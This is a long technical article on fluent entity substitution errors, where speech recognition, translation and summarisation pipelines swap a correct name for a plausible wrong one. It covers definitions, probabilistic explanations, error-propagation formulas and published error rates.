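# Fluent Entity Substitution Errors in Chained Speech, Translation and Summary Pipelines

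## What the error is and how a pipeline produces it

A fluent entity substitution is an error in which an AI system replaces the right name with a wrong but plausible one, leaving the sentence well formed. The name may refer to a person, place, organisation or product, all of which researchers call named entities. The error causes most trouble in a pipeline, a series of AI systems in which each takes the previous one's output as its input. In a typical pipeline for foreign-language recordings, speech recognition (ASR) turns the speech into text, machine translation (MT) translates the text, and a third system summarises the translation. If speech recognition gets a name wrong, someone who reads only the summary has few clues to the mistake.

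Chains like this are common. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of the field, describes transcribing speech and then summarising the transcript as still the most widely adopted approach. *VoxSumm* (2026) added translation to its pipeline. One model transcribed spoken news, and two separate instances of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised and translated it, in either order. A pipeline whose stages pass only text to each other is called a cascade. The alternative is a direct system, in which one model goes from speech to the final text without a separate transcript.

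### One sentence through three stages

In an invented example, a speaker at a company meeting held in English mentions a shipment of equipment, and the company wants a short summary in Spanish. Kaunas and Vilnius are Lithuanian cities about 100 kilometres apart.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Speech | "Ms Oyelaran approved the transfer to Kaunas. The Vilnius office will send a van on Friday." |
| Transcript | "Ms O'Leary approved the transfer to Kansas. The Vilnius office will send a van on Friday." |
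| Translation | "La Sra. O'Leary aprobó el traslado a Kansas. La oficina de Vilna enviará una furgoneta el viernes." |
| Summary | "O'Leary aprobó el traslado a Kansas." |

Speech recognition converts sound into words. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) explains that the system works out from the audio which speech sounds occurred, and uses patterns from its training data to predict the most probable sequence of words that fits them. "O'Leary" shares several sounds with "Oyelaran" and is far more common in English text, so the system can output "O'Leary" when the speaker says "Oyelaran".

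Much of the information in the recording never reaches the next stage. In the simplest arrangement, which *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) describes as a loosely coupled cascade, engineers build the speech recogniser and the translation system separately. Only the recogniser's single best transcript crosses the handoff, the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. If the recogniser gave "Kansas" a probability of 48% and "Kaunas" 41%, the transcript would contain only "Kansas", with no sign that the two were close. The transcript also omits intonation. In "this is my niece, Lucy", one of Sperber and Paulik's examples, only intonation shows whether Lucy is the niece or the person being spoken to, and the correct Japanese translation differs between the two.

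Even when the system completely fails to make out the words, its output may not show it. Harrington and her co-authors judged 69 stretches of their recordings unintelligible. The system wrote something for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without indicating a gap.

Machine translation converts the transcript into text in the other language, typically without access to the audio (*Is 42 the Answer to Everything in Subtitling-oriented Speech Translation?*, 2020). It usually handles names well, because the system can often copy them unchanged. *Who Are We Talking About?* (Gaido, Negri and Turchi, 2022) attributes the poor handling of person names in cascades largely to the speech recogniser and reports nearly perfect scores for the translation model itself. The Spanish sentence in the example is therefore an accurate translation of the wrong transcript. Translation does, however, discard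 the original wording, including its ambiguities. "Transfer" could mean a transfer of money, staff or goods, but Spanish uses "transferencia" for money and "traslado" for moving people or things, so a reader of the Spanish cannot tell that the English was ambiguous.

A summariser discards most of its input by design. In the example it drops the van, which looks like a minor logistical detail but was the only clue in the text that something was wrong, since nobody sends a van from Lithuania to Kansas. Summarisers can also drop expressions of doubt. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), a study of meeting assistants, lists failures in which they turn vague remarks into confident factual claims and present tentative discussion as a firm decision. If the speaker had said "Ms O-something, I think", the summary might still have read "O'Leary".

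*SAUCE* (2026) reports an error that arose in the same way in a real Spanish telephone call, in which a man named Carlos did not receive assistance. In the summary, this became Carlos not receiving attention when the pipeline included machine translation, and Carlos showing a lack of interest when speech recognition errors were added. The error is related to fluent entity substitution but is not an instance of it, because it changed a fact about Carlos rather than his name.

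### Three conditions

An error is a fluent entity substitution when it meets all of these:

1. Where the source (the original material, here the speech) names one entity, the output names a different one.
2. The sentence is grammatical and reads naturally.
3. The sentence is plausible in context, meaning the rest of the text that a reader of that output can see.

Under the plausibility condition, the same error can be classified differently at different stages. In the transcript, "Kansas" appears next to a van from Vilnius, and an attentive reader might question it. The summary keeps the name but leaves out that context, so nothing contradicts "Kansas" and the error becomes a fluent one. Plausibility also depends on the reader. A colleague who knows that no O'Leary works at the company would object at once, so the definition assumes a source-blind reader, meaning a person or model that sees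 the output but not the source and has only general knowledge.

The closest published count comes from Harrington's team. They took five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young British men from Bradford and Leicester, ran it through CrisperWhisper (a variant of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser), and judged by hand whether each substitution kept the meaning, made sense in context and sounded like the original. Of these substitutions, 26.5% changed the meaning but made sense and sounded similar. That figure covers all kinds of words, and only 7.4% of the substitutions were proper nouns, so it can't be used to estimate how often names go wrong in this way. In one case that fits the definition exactly, a speaker talked about Urdu lessons in Bradford, and the transcript had "You can do it in Brazil".

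The wrong name in these errors often sounds like the right one, but the definition does not require it. Gaido and his co-authors found a system that had replaced "Mr Allister" with "Mr Muhammadi". Without the recording, a reader would find this error no easier to detect than one where the names sound alike.

### What it is not

A misspelling still identifies the right entity, as when a system in the study by Gaido and colleagues wrote "Kozulin" for "Kazulin". An omission leaves the name out. Garbled text puts other words where the name should be, which makes the error visible. The same study has "English Tibetan core" for Ingrid Betancourt, and Harrington and colleagues have "battles were considered" for the town of Barnoldswick. *Why Aren't We NER Yet?* (Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how such errors break the grammar around them, with "Monday, May 14th" becoming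 "man day may for teen". Gaido's team argue that for an interpreter working live, a minor misspelling may not matter and an omission merely fails to help, while a wrong name does harm because it can distract or confuse.

A summary can also attach a real name to the wrong act. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, has a category called "wrong linking", for summaries that join the wrong pieces of real information, and another for swapped speakers. Suppose a Mr Brandt had asked for the transfer and the summary had him approving it. Brandt's name is in the recording, so a check that only looks up each name from the summary in the source would pass it. The same check would flag O'Leary. This difference is a good reason to treat the two errors separately, although they are harder to tell apart in summaries, where the system writes new sentences and a name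 in the output need not correspond to one particular name in the speech.

Invented content is harder to separate because researchers define it differently. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) told annotators to mark text as hallucination if it had "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio, a rule that excludes misheard names. The phrases they found most often were fillers such as "thank you" and "okay". Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, use a broader definition that includes plausible output that departs from the speech in meaning. In one of their examples, a system turned "probably I I had asthma" into "What about Erasmus?", and human annotators called this a hallucination even though "asthma" and "Erasmus" sound somewhat alike. It is not an entity substitution as defined here, because the speaker named nobody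 and there was no entity to replace. "Mr Muhammadi" stands where a real name should be, so it is a fluent entity substitution if the sentence around it reads fluently, but Barański's annotators might also have marked it as a hallucination. The categories overlap, and hallucination rates from different papers include different shares of wrong names.

### Hard cases

Some misspellings are also other people's names. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which scores transcripts by spelling similarity, does not count "Bryan Adam" as a significant error for "Bryan Adams". That seems right for the famous singer, since most readers will know who the speaker meant. But in the minutes of a firm that employs both a Bryan Adam and a Bryan Adams, the missing letter assigns an action to the wrong employee. The sensible test is which entity a reader without access to the source would take the name to mean. If it is the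 right one, the error is a misspelling, and if not, it is an entity substitution. The wrong entity may not even exist. If a summary mentions a Ms O'Leary, readers will believe she is real even if the company has no one by that name.

Counting letters cannot replace this test. Rajasekhar, Pohlhausen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Word Error Rate Enough?*, wanted to know whether deliberately obscured recordings still gave names away, and counted near-matches with the score

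$$\frac{2M}{a+b}\times 100,$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two strings. "Kaunus", a harmless misspelling of "Kaunas", matches it in five characters out of six and scores 83. "Kansas" also matches it in five characters, in the same order, and scores 83.

Conversely, a translation can change a name without error if the new name refers to the same entity. "Vilna" in the example is the Spanish name for Vilnius. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) notes that the film *Night at the Museum* has a Korean title that means "The Museum is Alive". A word-for-word translation of the English title would therefore be wrong.

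Sometimes an ordinary word replaces the name. Harrington's team found "Akalis", a Sikh term, written as "colleagues". The resulting sentence may read well, and the error may do as much damage as a wrong name would. The definition excludes such cases because the output doesn't name a wrong entity, and therefore leaves out some of the harm that fluent errors do to names.

### Fluency, adequacy and two error rates

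Translation specialists have long distinguished fluency from adequacy. Fluency is how well formed and natural a text is, regardless of the source. Adequacy is how fully and correctly it conveys the source. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, stress that a judge can assess fluency largely from the output but needs the source to assess adequacy. They list a changed named entity among the errors that a perfectly fluent translation can contain and that the output alone may not reveal. A pipeline complicates this further because each stage has its own input. The Spanish translation of the O'Leary sentence is adequate to the transcript, and the summary is adequate to the translation, but neither is adequate to the speech.

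The standard measure of speech recognition does little to expose the problem. Word error rate (WER) adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides by the number of words the speaker actually said:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

*Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) points out that word error rate (WER) can exceed 100%, because words the recogniser adds also count as errors. "Ms Oyelaran approved the transfer to Kaunas" has seven words, two of them wrong in the transcript, which gives a WER of 29%. But WER is normally computed over much longer texts. If a 1,000-word speech contains ten one-word names, and the recogniser gets all ten wrong and the other 990 words right, the WER is only 1%, which is an excellent score.

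These proportions are realistic, since names accounted for 183 of the 10,776 words in the English test messages that Mansoor and colleagues wrote to resemble everyday dictation. A system that got every name wrong and every other word right would have a WER of 1.7%. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in scanned documents from Uruguay's dictatorship, where wrong names could badly distort the meaning but barely change the error rates.

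Entity error rate, the share of named entities in the source that the output does not reproduce correctly in full, partly corrects for this. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts an entity as correct only if every word in it is correct. On the 1,000-word speech, the entity error rate is 100%. The choice of unit matters when names have several words. If the speech had five two-word names and the recogniser got only the surnames wrong, WER would be 0.5% and the entity error rate would still be 100%. Rajasekhar and colleagues count name words instead of whole names, which would give 50%.

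Their rate also leaves out inserted words, so it misses a real error in one of the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, where "York" became "New York". That is a different city, but the rate counts only wrong or missing name words, and the word "York" is present and correct.

Entity error rates, even strict ones, do not measure fluency, so "Kaunus", "cow nose" and "Kansas" each count as one wrong entity. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of accented conversation, also puts all misspelled or garbled proper nouns in one error category. Published rates of name errors therefore include both errors that a reader would notice and errors that a reader would miss, and the share that are fluent substitutions is unknown.

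## Why the errors read well and why later stages rarely undo them: the theory

A recogniser that cannot make out "Kaunas" could in principle write "cow nose". It often writes another real name instead, because of the way speech recognition chooses between candidates. The classical account treats the choice as a problem of probability. Given a recording $X$, the system looks for the most probable word sequence $W$, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, splits that probability into two factors:

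$$P(W\mid X)\;\propto\;P(X\mid W)\times P(W).$$

$P(X\mid W)$ is how likely the audio $X$ would be if the speaker had said $W$. The prior, $P(W)$, is how likely people are to say $W$ at all.

Suppose the recording fits "Kaunas" 50 times better than "Kansas", but "Kansas" is 1,000 times more common in sentences like this one. The odds are then

$$\frac{P(\text{Kansas}\mid X)}{P(\text{Kaunas}\mid X)}=\frac{1}{50}\times\frac{1000}{1}=20.$$

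With no other candidates, "Kansas" has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, so the system picks it. Nothing has malfunctioned, because "Kansas" would be right in 20 of every 21 such recordings if the prior matched what people say. But the prior comes from language of all kinds, and people at a company with an office in Vilnius mention Kaunas far more often than the average English speaker does.

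The same factor makes the error fluent. $P(W)$ applies to the whole word sequence, so it is low for "approved the transfer to cow nose" as well as for "Kaunas", because hardly anyone says either. The recogniser's output therefore tends to consist of common words in a common order. In the recordings from Bradford and Leicester, Harrington and colleagues found that the recogniser corrected grammar in this way, for instance by writing "for a long time" where the speaker said "for long time". It also turned "Khalsa Panth", a name for the Sikh community, into "Khartoum". But only about half of the substitutions made sense in context. One that didn't was "good monkey", an uncommon phrase made of common words, which replaced "Gurmukhi", the name of the script used for Punjabi.

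If this account is right, rare names should fail more often, and they do. According to *How to Recognize New Words* (2026), current systems still recognise names and other rare words far less reliably than common ones. Gaido and colleagues found that an older recogniser got 55.8% of name words right if they occurred at least three times in its training data and 4.5% if they were rarer. A name's origin also matters. When Gaido's team balanced the training data so that British and foreign names were equally frequent, accuracy was still 32.8% for British names and 23.6% for foreign ones, averaged over speech recognition and direct translation. Systems trained on English audio tend to force foreign sounds into English-like words, as with "Youngsen" for "Jensen", so a foreign name can have a poor match to the sound as well as a low prior probability.

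Poor audio should also hurt names more than other words. If background noise cut the advantage of "Kaunas" from 50:1 to 5:1, the odds in favour of "Kansas" would rise from 20:1 to 200:1. Mansoor and colleagues found a similar pattern in dictated messages. Every system they tested got names right less often than other words, but much of the gap came from messages that people had whispered or recorded with a fan running. No system had a clear gap on quiet English recordings, though these included only 123 name words, too few to rule out a modest gap.

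The most direct test is to change the prior and keep the audio the same. Alibaba did this by giving its recogniser a list of names to expect. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the share of listed person names transcribed correctly rose from 62.1% to 99.4%. In the example, a list that made the two places equally likely in advance would leave "Kaunas" ahead by 50 to 1. The same report includes a case where the sound could not help, because the Chinese names 张贵生 and 张桂生 are both pronounced Zhang Guisheng. The system wrote the wrong name when it processed the segment alone and the right one when it could use an earlier mention in the same session.

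### Recognisers that learn both factors together

Older recognisers stored the two factors in separate components. Most current ones are single neural networks that learn from recordings paired with transcripts and estimate $P(W\mid X)$ directly. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) loosely compares the encoder, which processes the audio, to the old acoustic model, and the decoder, which writes the text, to the old language model.

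A prior still exists inside such a network. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) defines it as

$$P_{\text{prior}}(W)=\sum_X P(W\mid X)\,p(X),$$

which is the network's output averaged over all possible recordings. Nobody can compute that sum efficiently, so engineers approximate it by feeding the decoder zeros or an average signal in place of the audio and recording which words it still expects. The quantity matters in practice. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*, explain that anyone who wants to add a separate language model by Bayes' rule must first estimate the built-in prior and subtract it. Otherwise common words would benefit twice.

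So the two-factor account still describes what current systems do, although no component stores the figure "50 to 1". It is less good at predicting which system will invent the most. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers: one without a language model, three versions of Whisper, which learns its prior from transcripts, and five built on language models already trained on large amounts of text. On Indian-accented English, the largest Whisper model added words at a rate of 9.6% of the words spoken, while all five recognisers built on language models stayed below 3.1%, even though they might be expected to invent the most. Whisper's errors included "perhaps we should just go and see what happens" for "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys".

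A network also doesn't simply fall back on its prior when it can no longer use the audio. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two recognisers, including the last block of the encoder, and classified 354 of the resulting outputs, none of which was a fluent invention. Without the last block, one system mostly produced garbled fragments and the other got stuck repeating itself. These failures were artificial, and the researchers were looking for sentences on a different topic, not single wrong names. Still, the result suggests that a fluent wrong name is more likely to come from partial evidence, as in the Kaunas example, than from a complete loss of the signal.

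A network may also represent some uncertainty that its output text doesn't show. *Listen to the Latents* (2026) reports that one speech model's internal activity is different at names than at other words. The difference is largest at the start of a name that the model writes in several pieces. The paper attributes this to uncertainty between similar-sounding spellings, such as those beginning "Carol" and "Karol".

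### What a text-only stage can recover

Let $N$ be the name the speaker said, $S$ the transcript, $T$ the translation and $U$ the summary. If each stage sees only the output of the one before it, then

$$I(N;S)\;\ge\;I(N;T)\;\ge\;I(N;U),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality: processing a text cannot add information about where the text came from. The condition matters. Sperber and Paulik express it for speech translation as an assumption that, once the transcript is fixed, the translation does not depend on the audio.

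Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove a more practical version. They show that the best possible guess of the right answer from the full text is at least as good as the best possible guess from a summary, because someone with the full text could write the same summary and then apply any method of guessing from it.

The Kaunas example shows why a good translation system does not correct such errors. If the system receives "the transfer to Kansas" with no other clues, the odds above imply that the transcript is right in 20 of 21 cases. A rule that changed "Kansas" to "Kaunas" would spoil 20 transcripts for each one it corrected, so the best policy is to copy the name.

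*Is 42 the Answer to Everything in Subtitling-oriented Speech Translation?* goes further and calls transcription errors "impossible to recover". The inequality does not support so strong a claim. It limits the information that later stages can have, but that limit is often well above zero because the rest of the text contains clues, such as the van from Vilnius. Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) give another example in *When End-to-End is Overkill*, a transcript in which someone records a transaction in an "immutable distributed lecture". A system that has learned about blockchains could work out that the speaker said "ledger". General knowledge can restore a name in the same way if, for example, a transcript mentions "the French president, Emmanuel Micron".

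A list of participants, by contrast, adds information from outside the chain, which raises the ceiling on what later stages can recover. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting assistants, includes a case in which the system recovered the technical names BLE and ARCBUS in the transcript only when it had the team's list of jargon. In another case, a system assigned a task to someone with an invented name, and matching the voice against stored samples of the participants corrected the name to Darren Okafor. A summariser with only the text could not have made that correction, because the voice match needed the recording.

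A recogniser can also pass more than one transcript to the next stage. Min's team measured how many of the spoken words appeared in a recogniser's output. The top transcript contained 92.0% of them, and the top 20 together contained 95.5%, so passing on all 20 would have supplied a little under half of the words missing from the first. The other 4.5% of spoken words appeared in none of the 20, so choosing among the transcripts could not have recovered them.

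Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, split a system's error into the minimum that its information allows and an excess that comes from using the information badly. A repair that only rereads the same reports can reduce only the excess, and lowering the minimum requires new access to the source. Their proofs concern planning systems whose reports are accurate but incomplete, which is an easier setting than a transcript with wrong names in it, but the split applies to any decision that rests on fixed information. Experiments in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also support going back to the source. The paper traces most of the loss in chains of AI agents to summaries of summaries, and that loss disappeared when each summary came from the original record.

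Giving a language model more background material does not always help it correct names. In *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech* (2025), the word error rate on names rose from 32.3% to 43.4% when a language model corrected transcripts using all of the background material, unfiltered. Names improved only when the researchers selected the relevant context and added information about how the names sound. Language models also tend to assign a higher probability to "Kansas" than to "Kaunas", so without such guidance they can repeat the recogniser's mistake or introduce a new one.

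### How errors add up along a chain

If later stages repair nothing, the damage is easy to calculate. Let $e_i$ be the chance that stage $i$ gets a name wrong when its input has the name right. The name comes through correctly only if every stage preserves it, so

$$P(\text{wrong at the end})=1-\prod_i(1-e_i).$$

With invented error rates of 5% for speech recognition, 2% for translation and 3% for summarising, a name's chance of surviving all three stages is $0.95\times0.98\times0.97=0.903$, so 9.7% of names end up wrong. If a text has 20 names that fail independently, the chance of at least one error is $1-0.903^{20}$, or 87%. Seven names are enough to make an error more likely than not. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the survival formula for equal error rates and gives the bound $(1-\varepsilon)^N\le e^{-\varepsilon N}$, where $\varepsilon$ is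 the error rate per step and $N$ is the number of steps.

This formula does not assume that the stages fail independently, though people often say it does, if each $e_i$ is measured on names that the earlier stages got right. Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results does assume independence. The names that survive speech recognition are disproportionately common ones, which a translation system probably also handles well, so a translation error rate measured on all names may be too high for the names that reach it.

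Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, use a similar product in a model of AI agents and list independence among their assumptions. They used separate measurements of single agents and handoffs to predict how often a chain of agents would successfully reconcile a ledger of 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Each prediction fell within 9 percentage points of the observed rate. That is encouraging for such a simple formula, but the test covered only one task and one model, and the errors were in accounts rather than names.

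Repairs need an extra term. If stage $i$ corrects a share $r_i$ of the wrong names that reach it, the share wrong after that stage is

$$p_i=p_{i-1}(1-r_i)+(1-p_{i-1})\,e_i.$$

With no repairs this gives 9.7% again. If translation and summarising each corrected a fifth of the errors they received, it would give 7.5%. Anchan and Sen's model offers a possible reason why $r_i$ may be small. They multiply the share of errors a checker can catch by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how far the checker's failures coincide with those of the system it checks. A checker that could otherwise catch half of all errors would catch only a fifth if $\rho$ were 0.6. Such overlap is likely in language pipelines because every stage has learned that Kansas is more common than Kaunas.

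The weakest assumption is that errors in the 20 names are independent. Meetings mention the same people repeatedly, and a system that gets "Oyelaran" wrong once may well get it wrong throughout. The table uses the same 9.7% error rate but shows the extreme case in which the mentions of a name are either all right or all wrong.

| 20 mentions made up of | Chance of at least one error | Average number wrong | Average number wrong when there is an error |
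|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different names | 87% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 names, 4 mentions each | 40% | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 name, 20 mentions | 9.7% | 1.9 | 20 |

Repeating the same error within a document concentrates errors in fewer documents without changing the average number. More documents are error-free, but the rest are much worse. The repetition also removes a warning sign, because a name that is wrong in the same way throughout a document looks consistent.

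Real systems fall somewhere between the extremes. In Harrington's recordings, "Bradford" came out right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. The errors also varied, with "Bradford" becoming "Baffin", "Brazil" and "profile". However, those counts combine different speakers, and the recogniser may have been more consistent with any one voice. Systems that use earlier text as context should be more consistent still. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes names that the system transcribes the same way once they have appeared earlier in a session. Its examples are all corrections, but the same mechanism could presumably preserve a wrong first guess. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that when a language model generates text, one wrong choice at an important word leads it to write a continuation that fits the mistake,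 so errors cluster. The paper bases this on other people's studies, not its own measurements.

### Error rate and detectability

These formulas describe how many names are wrong, but not how many of those errors a reader without the source could notice. If $e$ is the error rate and $d$ is the share of errors such a reader could still notice, then the share of all names that are wrong in a way that reader could not notice is $e(1-d)$.

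A system's error rate can fall while the number of errors a reader would miss rises. Suppose system A gets 10 names in 100 wrong and a careful reader could spot 8 of them, while system B gets 5 wrong and the reader could spot 2. B has half the error rate but leaves 3 hidden errors, compared with A's 2. Among the names that look right, 3.1% are wrong in B's output and 2.2% in A's. A stronger prior could cause this because it corrects many errors but makes some of the remaining ones more plausible. How often this happens with names is an open question.

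Harrington's team give a rough idea of $d$ for words in general. Among the substitutions that changed the meaning, 54.4% made no sense in context, so an attentive reader might notice them. The other 45.6% read sensibly, and they include the similar-sounding errors described earlier, which even a reviewer with the recording might miss. The team also note that the best recognisers made errors on 20–30% of words in 2005 and make them on about 4.4% now, but neither figure shows what share of the errors a reader could have caught.

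Later stages can lower $d$ without changing $e$, as the summary did when it dropped the van from Vilnius. Correction can have a similar effect. If an editing step fixed all 8 of system A's visible errors and changed nothing else, the error rate would fall from 10% to 2%, and all the remaining errors would be hidden. A reader who found no mistakes in the edited text would still not know whether it contained hidden ones.

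Alibaba's tests of automatic tidying, in which the recogniser removes hesitations and repetitions as it transcribes, show that text can become much more readable but, if anything, slightly less accurate. On the company's five-point scale, readability rose from 2.53 to 3.44, while faithfulness to the speech fell from 3.51 to 3.44. The result was similar when a separate language model rewrote the raw transcript, with scores of 3.51 for readability and 3.47 for faithfulness.

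## How often speech, translation and summary systems get names wrong

Published error rates for names range from under 4% to over 60%. The studies tested systems of different ages on recordings of varying difficulty, and they counted errors in different ways. Nearly all the rates are for a single stage of a pipeline.

### Person names in the European Parliament

Much of the early evidence comes from one test set, NEuRoparl-ST. *Is “moby dick” a Whale or a Bird?* (Gaido, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) introduced the set, which consists of English speeches in the European Parliament and their Spanish, French and Italian translations. A professional interpreter marked roughly 1,500 to 1,600 named entities in each language, including dates, numbers and sums of money as well as people and places. The team's speech recogniser reproduced about 84% of these entities, and its speech translation systems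 got 67–71% right. For person names alone, the translation systems got 37–40% right.

A year later, Gaido and colleagues looked for the reasons. Their recogniser got 38% of the words in person names right (50 of 130). To predict which ones it would get right, they trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. These questions could be about how often the word occurred in the training data, which country the named person came from and which country the speaker represented. The first and most informative question was whether the word occurred at least three times in training, the threshold that separated the accuracies of 56% and 5% mentioned earlier. The later questions mostly reflected chance features of the sample. One was whether the speaker was Danish, because the only Danish speaker had mentioned a politician called Kolarska-Bobinska, whose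 name the systems always missed.

The team then tested the effect of nationality directly. The recogniser got 52% of words in British names right and 36% of words in other names. British names were about twice as frequent in the training data, but a gap remained when the researchers retrained the systems with the frequencies balanced. The speaker's accent, for which nationality served as a stand-in, mattered much less. Accuracy was 41% for names spoken by British members and 37% for names spoken by others. With balanced training data, the figures were 30% and 33%. With only 130 words, the test could have missed a moderate effect of accent.

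### Speech recognition in 2026

Current recognisers do far better on names, at least when the names are familiar and the recording is good. In October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven systems, two of which they also ran in a configuration that tidies the text. The systems got between 81% and 95% of the 183 name words right. The best configuration made 9 errors, and the worst, Deepgram's Nova-3 without its custom vocabulary option, made 34. Nova-3 was 9.7 percentage points less accurate on names than on other words, the only gap that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Yet that gap added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. Across the systems, names made up 3–5% of the wrong words.

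The test was probably easier than many real recordings, for two reasons. The scripts mention people and products such as Maria and Notion, whose names will have appeared many times in a recogniser's training data. One member of the research team also read all the messages from a script. The 34 errors include names that a system left out as well as names that it replaced.

Recognisers do worse on conversation by people learning English. *Beyond WER*, from the language-learning company Stimuler, tested recognisers on about 6,000 recordings from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Stimuler's old recogniser, Parakeet, reproduced only 54–55% of the named entities. Whisper, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni and a commercial service from AssemblyAI reproduced 77–82%. A small model that Stimuler had trained on name-rich recordings from each region reached 80–85%. Word error rate was again a poor guide to entity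 errors. On the Indian recordings, AssemblyAI's system had a word error rate of 7.2% but missed 21% of the entities.

These figures probably overstate the number of wrong names, because the scoring required an exact match. "Agatha cristee" for Agatha Christie counted as an error, just as another author's name would have. The reference transcripts may also contain errors, because they came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company preferred its transcripts to those of professional annotators, who had made mistakes with unfamiliar local foods, bands and cultural references. A person checked 250 recordings from each region. In the rest, fluent errors are the kind most likely to remain. If Gemini wrote a plausible but wrong name, the scoring would have penalised a recogniser that got the name right and rewarded one that made the same mistake.

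It is less clear whether building a recogniser on a large language model helps with names. Deng and colleagues, at Microsoft, report that in preliminary experiments such systems were noticeably better at entities than traditional ones. They also compared two systems with the same language model, audio encoder and training strategy. The standard system got 11.0% of entities wrong, averaged over eight sets of recordings on subjects such as banking, gaming and surgery. The other system, which first wrote a short analysis of what the speaker was talking about, got 9.2% wrong. It also used a different component to connect the audio to the language model, and with an ordinary connector its error rate was 10.1%. About half of the improvement therefore came from the connector.

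Among the publicly available models in the same study, Whisper, which is not built on a large language model, got 9.5% of entities wrong. Of the models that are built on one, Qwen3-Omni got 9.2% wrong, Voxtral 10.1%, Gemma 3n 16.4% and Qwen2.5-Omni 18.0%. These models differ in size and training data as well as design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model, but it does show that using one doesn't guarantee accurate names.

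The choice of recordings can matter more than the choice of system. *RECOVER* (2026), a study of automatic correction, found that Whisper reproduced 96.4% of entities in ContextASR-Bench, a public test set, before correction. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the study's corrector raised the share of entities reproduced by 14.1 percentage points, so the uncorrected transcripts must have missed at least 14.1% of entities. The table below compares Whisper's results on several sets of recordings. The first four rows are for the large-v3 version.

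| Recordings | Study | Names Whisper got wrong or left out |
|---|---|---|
| ContextASR-Bench | *RECOVER* | 3.6% |
| Patient histories | Deng and colleagues | 4.4% |
| Scripted dictation | Mansoor and colleagues | 12.0% |
| Gaming | Deng and colleagues | 15.1% |
| English learners in Indonesia | *Beyond WER* | 20.8% |
| English learners in Latin America | *Beyond WER* | 23.1% |

The dictation figure is per word in a name and the others are per whole entity, but that difference is too small to explain a sixfold range. Finding out how often a recogniser will get names wrong in a particular setting requires testing it on recordings from that setting.

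Such a test also needs a reliable list of the names that speakers said, and software is poor at compiling one. Szymański and colleagues trained a model to find entities in text and ran it on error-free transcripts of 44 company phone calls. Its F1 score, which combines the share of entities found with the share of its findings that were right, was 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.83 on text like its training data. For product names it was 0.10. Simple rules, such as treating capitalized words as names, don't work well either. In the dictation scripts, only 156 of the 327 capitalized words in mid-sentence belonged to names. A study that relies on software to find the names may therefore leave many of them out of its error rate.

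### How many of the errors are fluent

Gaido and colleagues made the closest available count of fluent entity substitutions. Two of them read every error on a person's name and sorted it into one of four categories:

- a misspelling that sounds much like the right name
- a different person's name
- other words, including names of places
- an omission

The original recogniser's most common errors were leaving a name out and replacing it with a different name, closely followed by replacing it with other words. The team then trained a new recogniser on speech in several languages. For names from those languages, 66% of its outputs were correct or slightly misspelt, about 15% were a different person's name, and the remaining 19% or so were other words or omissions. Not counting misspellings, somewhat under half of the failures were a different person's name.

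These figures only approximate a count of fluent substitutions, because the annotators did not record whether the rest of the sentence made sense, and the second category misses cases in which a place name replaced a person's. The errors may read so well because, in more than 80% of cases, the system produced a person's name where one belonged, even if it was the wrong one.

The new recogniser is also a small example of accuracy improving while errors become harder to notice. Its overall accuracy on name words rose from 38% to 46%, partly because it left out fewer names. It got some of the British names that the old system had omitted right, but replaced others with different names. Where the old system had omitted names from languages that were not in the training data, the new one wrote different names or other words. A wrong name may not prompt a reader to check the recording, as a gap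 might. For names from the newly added languages, however, the system made fewer replacements and more misspellings.

A newer recogniser's transcripts of casual conversation suggest that a larger share of name errors are visible nonsense. Harrington and colleagues found 1,341 errors in just over an hour of conversation, equivalent to about 10% of the transcripts' content. Substitutions made up 59% of the errors, and 7.4% of those substitutions, or about 60, involved proper nouns. The paper's main examples include twelve different wrong versions of place names and religious terms, most of them ordinary words. "Eccleshill", a district of Bradford, became "a cool little", "Siri Hazur Sahib" became "silly has also", and "Leicester" became "less time", "less to" and "let's".

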